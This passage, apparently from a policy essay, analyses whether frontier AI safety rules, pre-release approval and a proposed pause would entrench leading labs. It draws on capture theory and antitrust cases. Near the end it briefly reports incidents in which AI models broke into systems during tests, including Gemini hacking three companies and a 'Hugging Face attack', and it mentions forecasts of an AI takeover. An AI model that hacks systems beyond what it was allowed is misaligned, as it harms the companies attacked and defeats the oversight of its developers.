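| Yearly revenue | Compliance bill as a share of revenue |
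|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 10% |
| $100 million | 50% |

The actual cost could be higher. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Anthropic chose to buy this service, and the law might require much less, so the contract is a poor guide to what a small lab would pay. But it suggests how much a large lab can spend on evaluation without much trouble.

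### What happens at a size threshold

Lawmakers can remove this burden from small firms by exempting them. Illinois's SB 315 uses a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. If firms below that threshold were exempt, the company with $100 million in revenue would pay nothing instead of half its revenue.

The exemption means that a lab's compliance costs jump from zero to $50 million when its revenue reaches $500 million. A lab that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs would earn about $100 million just below that threshold and half as much just above it. Its revenue would have to grow to $750 million before it earned $100 million again. Such a lab might hold back its growth, or sell itself to an incumbent for which another $50 million hardly matters.

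Lawmakers could phase the duties in. If compliance costs rose evenly from zero at $500 million of revenue to $50 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of sales would add 10 cents of compliance cost and 20 cents of profit, so a lab would always gain by growing. Some duties are hard to divide this way, however, such as admitting an evaluator.

A revenue test also misses companies that spend heavily before they have much to sell, so Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulation adds a test based on research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research spending is above $1 billion. The spending test covers labs that have no customers but can still build a dangerous model. It also covers well-funded newcomers, the companies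 most likely to challenge the leaders. For a newcomer spending $1 billion on research, the $50 million bill would equal 5% of that budget.

A third kind of threshold is based on the computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Hot Air quotes a critic who objects that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP when today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶.

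The gap is also large in money. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁷ costs about $1.4 billion. A law with only the lower threshold could impose costs of $50 million a year on a company that had spent $14 million training its model. The critic's objection would be serious if the bill had no other test, but the bill should keep the framework's tests for revenue and research spending, which would exempt a company of that size. Even so, chips get cheaper, so each year more companies will be able to afford a training run of any given size.

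### Approval before release

A challenger needs time as well as money to get a license. In June, Amodei compared his preferred system to the US Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Models would have to pass technical tests before release, and an agency could block or withdraw those that posed unacceptable risks.

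A three-month review would delay an incumbent's new model as much as a newcomer's, but the incumbent could sell its existing models in the meantime. A newcomer that spent $100 million a month on chips and staff would have to find another $300 million, six times the yearly compliance bill in the example, before its first sale. Investors would also have to accept the risk that the agency would reject the model.

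A shortage of inspectors could also favor the leaders. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and labs could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If few firms had the skill to register, newcomers would have to bid for their time against the richest companies in the industry. A public testing agency that took models in order of arrival would avoid the bidding but might have a long queue.

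### Limits on open-weight models

Open-weight models are unusually strong challengers on price, because users don't have to pay the developer each time they run one. Chinese ones cost as little as a thirtieth as much as their American competitors, and in November Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, Freedom Bunker reports. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, called open weights the main threat to profits from frontier models. He predicted that a sufficiently frightened public would let governments ban open weights and allow only "trusted developers", according to *What's Happening Now*, a web page on the AI debate.

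None of the five legislative principles, as Hot Air lists them, bans open weights, but a rule can exclude open-weight models without naming them. A lab that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model, monitor its users and stop others from using it to train a successor, but it can't do any of this once it has published the weights. A law requiring developers to keep such control after release would force open-weight developers to change their whole business model, while closed labs would only have to add some safeguards.

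The safety concern is also strongest here. If an open-weight model turns out to help people make biological weapons, nobody can recall the copies. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that the scaling of open models was going down "a very dangerous path", so he held this view long before Kimi threatened Anthropic's sales. His view could still be wrong, and a restriction could still go further than the danger requires. A ban on publishing weights above a tested level of biological capability would leave most open models on the market, while a ban on all large open models would remove the cheap competitors along with the dangerous ones.

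### When competitors write the safety standard

Altman supported Pachocki's proposal and said frontier developers should jointly set norms for evaluating models, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The developers have the expertise to do this, but AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model clears it. The choice of test can matter as much as the pass mark. For example, OpenAI's perplexity figures are measured on its own internal code, and a model trained on a different style of code might score worse without being less capable.

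Two American cases show how companies have used safety codes against a rival's product. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel had a newer version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether its safety code allowed a time delay. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the answer himself and suggested that a boiler with a time delay might run dangerously low on water. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the answer to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's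 product was unsafe. The men did not have to change the code, because an official-looking interpretation of it was enough. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the men had used its authority, even though they had acted without its approval.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the tubes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Most were steel, and Indian Head made a plastic version that was cheaper to install. It asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve plastic in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to the members' annual meeting in 1980.

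Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel tubes, and other steel companies packed the meeting by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

The safety question was real, because burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubes were unsafe, and that it had broken none of the association's rules. It still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument that influencing a private code had the same legal protection as lobbying a legislature. So a lab can sincerely believe that a rival's model is dangerous and still break the law in how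 it keeps that model off the market.

These rulings offer an AI challenger limited protection. The Supreme Court ruled for Hydrolevel eleven years after the letter and for Indian Head eight years after the vote, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead within weeks. The rulings also wouldn't help much if the labs persuaded Congress to write the same standard into law, because the antitrust laws leave companies largely free to lobby for rules that hurt their competitors.

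Anthropic's draft bill is some evidence against the idea that the company wants heavy regulation to burden its rivals. According to Baker Botts, the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the government would have to ask a federal judge. A company trying to keep challengers out would probably ask for a lower threshold and a faster procedure. The draft looks more like an attempt to limit what regulators could do to Anthropic itself.

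### Access to the strongest models

A lab can also affect competition by choosing who may use its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

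Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket that the project could break antitrust law. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while makers of competing browsers waited. The project's members included CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, but no smaller cybersecurity firms. It was unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Singh also worried that security practices the members agreed on could become industry standards, which would create entry barriers for companies outside the project.

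A security project has to leave some people out, because a tool that finds flaws also helps those who want to exploit them. That reason justifies excluding unknown applicants better than it justifies excluding an established browser maker with millions of users to protect. The general head start was also short, since Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, about two months after Glasswing began. That is long enough to fix many flaws and perhaps to win some customers, but probably too short to entrench Google or CrowdStrike.

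Anthropic may have lost sales by holding back its Mythos models, and Amodei has said that doing so probably erased much of the company's lead of several months. But a lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it in its own research. In June, Howard accused Anthropic of doing this while planning to sabotage others who tried to use the model for frontier research. A waiting period would reduce the advantage of private use, because for 60 to 90 days the leader couldn't use its new model for capability research either.

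### How many challengers frontier rules would reach

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plans would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. His answer in November was that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". This is a good answer for most of the AI industry. For example, Brivael Le Pogam, a critic of the plan who co-founded an AI video startup, says the rules would let incumbents keep newcomers out, but his own company would probably have no obligations under them unless it began training frontier models.

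Training costs also keep out far more companies than safety rules would. Under the assumptions used earlier, the computing for one frontier training run costs $1.4 billion, and a $50 million compliance bill adds less than 4%. A company that can raise $1.4 billion can usually raise another $50 million. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes a small oligopoly that controls the technology AI applications depend on, where training is costly and only three cloud providers are dominant. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly but accept that building the world's best model requires enormous fixed costs.

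The two papers disagree about how much competition followers provide, which affects how much harm a frontier rule could do. If Goldstein and Salib are right that followers can keep matching the best models cheaply, a rule that spares followers would leave most of the competition in place, and a rule against open weights would do the most damage. Narechania and Sitaraman consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other competition. In their view, customers depend more on rivalry among the few leading companies, so losing even one serious challenger would matter.

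Tech Trenches objects that a lab trying to reach the frontier would carry the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. That is true, but only a few labs are in this position, and compliance costs are unlikely to stop them. They have more to fear from rules that slow them down. A challenger with rich investors can pay for evaluators, but it can't spend its way to the frontier under a speed limit that holds every lab to the same pace.

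## What regulatory-capture theory predicts, and how capture is proved

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Labs can't force a rival to slow down if it never agreed to, but a government can. A captured pause law would give the leading labs a restraint on competition that they could not lawfully arrange among themselves.

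George Stigler is the economist most closely associated with regulatory capture, and his work on cartels also explains why verification helps them. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his famous article on the subject never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

### What industries want from the state

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for money, for barriers against new competitors, for limits on substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or for fixed prices.

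Cash subsidies are less useful to an industry's existing companies if newcomers can claim them too. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to share it with every company that entered the business. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew greatly.

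Regulators can also hold newcomers back without shutting them out. A new savings and loan company, for example, could not attract deposits by paying more than the usual rate in its community. A common limit on the pace of AI development would hold back a company trying to catch up in much the same way.

In Stigler's account, voters put up with such rules because each loses too little to find out about them and fight them. The oil limits cost each American about $25 a year. In the earlier two-lab example, a slowdown cost users $50 billion a year and earned each lab an extra $15 billion. If 500 million people shared the loss equally, each would lose $100. Few would write to a legislator over $100, but a lab could spend $1 billion on politics and still come out far ahead. Stigler also guessed that concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying, since a company with few competitors has less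 reason to leave the expense to the others. This would apply to frontier AI, which is among the most concentrated industries.

But AI labs also sell to banks, software companies and other large businesses, which have much more than $100 at stake. Stigler found that occupations whose members worked mostly for businesses were less likely to have licensing laws, and he thought this was because employers had reason to oppose licensing. His theory therefore predicts that labs are less likely to get a rule that would hurt large, organised customers.

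Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where trucks were less of a threat to the railroads and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a legislature that cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so part of this result also fits the theory that regulation serves the public. Stigler also tried to explain when states first licensed 11 occupations. Only 9 of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all 9 were in the direction he expected. An anniversary article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of his paper.

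### Why capture is rarely total

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, qualified the theory. In his model a politician needs support from both industry and voters. Higher prices win industry support by raising profits but lose support among voters, so the politician looks for the price that maximizes total support.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make and customers buy 30 − p units at a price of p dollars. The industry's profit is (p − 10)(30 − p), which is highest at a price of $20. These are the effects of raising the price a dollar at a time:

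| Price rise | Gain to the industry | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 to $11 | $19 | $19.50 |
| $16 to $17 | $7 | $13.50 |
| $17 to $18 | $5 | $12.50 |
| $19 to $20 | $1 | $10.50 |

Even a politician who counts a dollar of profit twice as heavily as a dollar lost by customers would stop raising the price at $17, because the last few dollars of increase would add little to the industry's profit and still hurt customers. Only a politician who ignored customers altogether would raise it to $20.

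If Peltzman is right, a captured pause law would probably contain real concessions to the public. An exemption for small companies would then be weak evidence that the labs did not influence the law. Stigler also saw politics favour small firms in the oil import scheme, which gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use and the largest 3.8%.

A rule can also hurt small firms without any capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules may still do more good than harm.

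### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, representatives of the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of the rules.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used laws that close bars on Sundays to explain how industries get regulation that favors them. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because bars are their competition. The Baptists supply a reason that a politician can defend in public, and the bootleggers can supply money. Yandle thought that industries succeed most often when there is a serious public concern to address, as there was with alcohol.

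Regulators have their own reasons to prefer some rules. Yandle noted that a simple rule applied to everybody leaves regulators fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce and has "a false ring of fairness". Those advantages would give them a reason to favour a common speed limit, the version that suits the leader best.

Nobody in Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers has to be lying. The R Street Institute, a think tank, writes that such alliances "need not be cynical". The Baptists may be right about alcohol even if the bootleggers profit. A frontier lab could even be both Baptist and bootlegger, believing in a rule and profiting from it.

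An AI pause could have bootleggers outside the labs too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the established groups whose economic interests AI may threaten. A pause would delay competition from AI, so these groups might support a stricter one than any lab wants.

Baptists and bootleggers can both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, but bootleggers have reason to oppose raids on illegal stills. Similarly, a lab's position on the parts of a pause law that would cost it money is better evidence of its motives than its support for the law as a whole.

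### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often allege capture but seldom prove it. They partly blame Stigler, who held that we should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Almost every regulation makes somebody richer, so a scholar using this method can find apparent evidence of capture in almost any of them.

They ask for three things from anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy:

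1. An account of what the public interest requires, specific enough that others could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry that intentionally pursued the shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that a company would benefit from a law establishes none of these. The company might benefit from a law that serves the public well, or from a legislator's mistake. Showing a motive isn't enough either, because most companies have a motive to shape the rules that govern them in their own favor.

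Evidence can suggest capture without proving it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the railroads' new regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was making a prediction, and that his letter does not show what the commission later did. They think the airline regulator that Stigler criticised comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find industry's role hard to prove.

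Suppose the first draft of a pause bill contains a ceiling, but the final law contains a common speed limit instead. Independent experts conclude that the ceiling would have reduced the danger as much and harmed competition less. The leading lab's emails show that it pushed for the change to stop a follower from catching up, and the bill's sponsors confirm that they changed the text at its request. Without the emails, the lab could say it thought the speed limit was safer, and the case for capture would be much weaker.

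This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real capture. For example, it doesn't cover a lab that sincerely confuses its own interest with the public's, because that lab hasn't knowingly steered policy away from the public interest. Such a lab can still do as much damage as a cynical one. Antitrust law can be stricter, since Allied Tube lost its case even though the jury accepted that its safety concerns were partly genuine. Carpenter and Moss's standard is meant for people who claim that capture has happened. A legislator drafting a pause law doesn't need proof of bad intent before closing off an opportunity for abuse.

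Proof of capture also wouldn't settle whether to repeal the law. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. Suppose a law imposes the slowdown from the two-lab example and costs users $50 billion a year, $10 billion of which comes from a clause on prices that the labs lobbied for. If the law prevents $100 billion in expected harm a year, the capture is weak and Congress should remove the clause. If it prevents only $10 billion, the capture is strong and Congress should repeal or replace the law, because it would still cost users $40 billion a year without the clause.

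### When industry weakens the rules

Stigler worried about industries that seek regulation. Much of the more recent concern is about industries that get rid of it or stop regulators from enforcing it. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. One method is federal preemption, where a national rule overrides stricter state ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

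Carpenter and Moss suspect that companies unite more easily behind weaker rules, which can save all of them money, than behind entry barriers, which help some at the expense of others. This seems right for the AI industry. Anthropic, Meta and a small startup would all save money if an agency stopped enforcing its testing rules, but they would disagree about a license that only large labs could afford.

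The AI policy experts whom Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed also worried mainly about weak regulation. The researchers asked 17 of them what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies might achieve it. The experts feared that there would be no regulation, that it would be too weak or that it would emphasise some goals too much over others. They named these channels of influence most often:

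| Channel | Experts who named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting means steering attention towards some problems and away from others. Cultural capture through status happens when officials adopt a company's views because they admire it. The counts reflect which channels experts had in mind, but don't measure how often any channel changed a policy. The study came out almost two years before Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, so it describes an earlier debate.

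The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* classifies the ways large AI companies influence regulation. It draws remedies, such as binding rules on contacts between government and industry, from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge on the use of "AI safety" as an argument against regulatory oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies and have to rely on them for expertise.

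The same bill could both raise entry barriers and weaken the regulator. In Anthropic's draft bill, for example, the high threshold for blocking a model could be evidence of corrosive capture, and the cost of the testing rules could be evidence of an entry barrier. To call either one capture, a critic would still have to identify a better rule and show that Anthropic knowingly steered Congress away from it.

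### Why antitrust law doesn't reach lobbying

The railroads' fight with the truckers, from which Stigler drew his data on weight limits, also led to the main American ruling on lobbying and antitrust, the Supreme Court's 1961 decision in *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors*. Twenty-four railroads had hired a public relations firm to turn Pennsylvania against the trucking industry, and the firm made their propaganda look like the spontaneous opinion of independent groups. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the campaign led the governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act.

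The Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. It held that trying to influence the passage or enforcement of laws does not violate the Sherman Act, even if the aim is to destroy a competitor and the methods are deceptive. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court confirmed that competitors may also lobby officials together. Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. It rests partly on the constitutional right to petition the government, which includes asking for laws that would hurt a competitor.

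The doctrine has an exception for shams. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a claim that a group of trucking companies had joined forces to oppose their rivals' applications for operating rights. It held that the doctrine would not protect the companies if they were using the proceedings only to harass their rivals. So an AI lab that filed baseless objections to every challenger's license could lose its immunity. A lab that made a serious objection and hoped to win would normally keep it, even if its purpose was to hurt the challenger.

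The doctrine protects the request for a law, but not a private agreement the companies make alongside it. Five labs could jointly ask Congress for a 90-day wait between models. If they also agreed to start waiting before Congress acted, a customer could sue over that agreement. An official's approval alone would not make it immune.

If Congress imposed the wait, antitrust suits over it would fail. The main danger would then be capture, because the law might contain terms that the leading labs had wanted for their own benefit. A later Congress could repeal those terms, but Yandle warns that a rule interest groups have fought for is hard to reform, because those who gain from it will fight to keep it.

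## The charge that AI risk warnings serve the leading companies

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source software. That October, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

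Critics have since used the term "regulatory capture" for several different accusations. Some say the labs exaggerate the danger. Others accept the danger but don't want the labs to write the rules, and a few think a pause would create a cartel even if everyone involved meant well. Evidence about the labs' motives helps test the first accusation but is almost irrelevant to the last.

### Whether the labs exaggerate the danger

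David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, has made this accusation for longer than most. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). By August 2026 he was attacking a plan to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that China would win while American models waited in line.

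Sacks made his best case in a post on X the day after Amodei's September essay, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they also had selfish reasons to do so, because a model that enabled a serious cyberattack would expose its maker to huge product-liability claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. If the labs instead made a slowdown conditional on getting the regulation they wanted, he would take it as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

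Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". That is a fair challenge to a single lab, but a weaker one when addressed to two. If Anthropic and OpenAI really are a duopoly, a court could easily treat an agreement between them not to build it as a naked restraint of trade, and encouragement from a presidential adviser wouldn't protect them. If each slows down separately, both may lose their lead to Google, whose best model was only five points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index by mid-November.

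Amodei's forecasts are more open to the charge of exaggeration than his account of what has already happened. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he got from that attack to forecasting a possible takeover of the internet within six to twelve months.

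The incidents are hard to dismiss as marketing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google did not disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test until the Wall Street Journal asked about it months later. A company that wanted to frighten the public into regulating AI is unlikely to have kept quiet. The incidents are strong evidence that the labs didn't invent the danger, but much weaker evidence for forecasts of a catastrophe within a year.

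### Whether the labs should write the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes his own warnings. He objects that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first whenever they conflict with those warnings, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also notes that Amodei wants the government to require every lab to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would rather have public authorities set the terms, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

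Industry influence could produce rules that are too strict or too weak. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) warns of overly strict rules, and compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that generic manufacturers can't get through it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, fear a federal law that requires some basic disclosures and stops states from requiring more. They recall that in 2019, when campaigners wanted to ban police use of facial recognition, several technology companies announced their support for regulation. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided only for optional audits and consultation.

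Karpf's objection applies even if Amodei is completely sincere, because a sincere person can mistake his company's interest for the public's. But the objection is about who should decide, so it is not a reason to reject a particular rule that independent experts also recommend.

### A cartel whatever the motive

The American Conservative concedes that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions" but argues that his proposals would still lead to a cartel, because labs that now lose money could spend less on racing each other. The magazine also compares embedded evaluators to a rule requiring railroads to publish their rates, which the railroads themselves lobbied for. Published rates exposed any railroad that secretly undercut the others. This is Stigler's point about verification, and it applies even if the evaluators are honest.

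The American Conservative's other historical comparison is weaker. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted trade associations that would keep prices high. He wanted the plan to cover only firms with at least 50 employees, which the magazine calls "the 'frontier' threshold of its time". But small firms left out of a cartel are free to undercut it, so a threshold like that helps the members only if something else, such as the cost of training a frontier model, prevents the small firms from growing.

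Whether this version of the charge holds depends on what the agreement restricts and how much competition remains outside it, so evidence of good character would not answer the charge.

### Anthropic's conduct, and China

In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that Anthropic's conduct weakened the case for antitrust relief. An exemption would trust companies with a power the law normally denies them, so how a lab has treated its competitors matters even if its safety argument is sound. Howard alleged that month that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. If true, this would be a good reason to attach strict conditions to an exemption, but it would not show that Anthropic's warnings are false.

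Some safety advocates also criticize Anthropic, but for building AI rather than for warning about its risks. Albergotti reports that in a video debate, the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but called the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the plan's supporters of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto. The accusation is partly right. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and he wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese labs whatever they agreed to. But he asks for coordination with China in his third step, so he does not want to exclude it from AI governance altogether.

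The American Conservative makes nearly the opposite complaint, that an agreement with China would remove the cheap Chinese models that compete with Anthropic. Critics can find a commercial advantage in either excluding or including China, so China's place in the plan is weak evidence of Amodei's motive for proposing it.

### What the replies establish

People worried about AI escaping human control long before any of these companies existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. This is fairly strong evidence that he did not invent his concern to protect Anthropic's market share. It is much weaker evidence that commercial interest plays no part in his present proposals, because people can find ways to profit from beliefs they have held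 for years.

Some people who share the concern have no stake in a frontier lab's success. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Employees are less independent, since many of the 1,200 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" presumably own shares in the companies they work for. Jacob Coxon is more independent than they are. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after no more than four months, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

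Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) suggests that Coxon's resignation was part of a campaign. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted, and the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people who run groups funded through the philanthropy of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. These facts suggest that somebody organised the publicity, but not that Coxon disbelieved what he wrote. Tallinn was also funding AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so his worry may have led him to invest in the company rather than the reverse.

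The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. A company that uses fear to sell itself as the safe choice would want him to give the estimate but not to admit the lack of a plan. His admission is therefore better evidence of sincerity than most of the company's calls for regulation.

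The critics have commercial interests too. Andreessen, Sacks and Ng have all invested in AI startups, which strict rules could hurt. Neither their investments nor Amodei's shares prove an argument wrong. If anyone can check an argument's premises, it doesn't matter who makes it. Hugging Face published a forensic timeline of the July attack and METR investigated it, so nobody has to take Amodei's word that it happened. Motives matter more when the evidence is private. Only people inside a lab and outsiders it admits have seen its unreleased models, so Amodei's financial interest is a good reason to want a second opinion about them.

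Many of the people most worried about AI also think Amodei's plan is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress regulates it, Common Dreams reports. The bill would hurt Anthropic far more than help it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can yet tell reliably which models will be dangerous. They warn that Amodei's plan could become regulatory capture, giving companies official approval to continue as dangerously as before. Such criticism undermines the claim that the safety movement works for Anthropic, but Anthropic could still be seeking rules it finds acceptable.

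### What the labs have lobbied for

A lab's behaviour is evidence of its motive only if that behaviour is more likely under one motive than another. Suppose a lab that sincerely wants safety has a 60% chance of supporting some bill, and a lab that only wants protection from competitors has a 30% chance. If the lab supports the bill, the odds that it is sincere double. If both kinds of lab had a 60% chance of supporting the bill, the odds would stay the same.

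California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed roughly the kind of regulation that Andreessen and Ng had accused the large labs of wanting. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm and Ng. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of those changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

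Most of the leading labs opposed a bill that would have applied mainly to companies their own size. This is strong evidence against the claim that the labs as a group were using fear to obtain regulation, at least in 2024. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret, because a lab might sincerely want to fix a flawed bill or might, out of self-interest, want to soften one it expected to pass.

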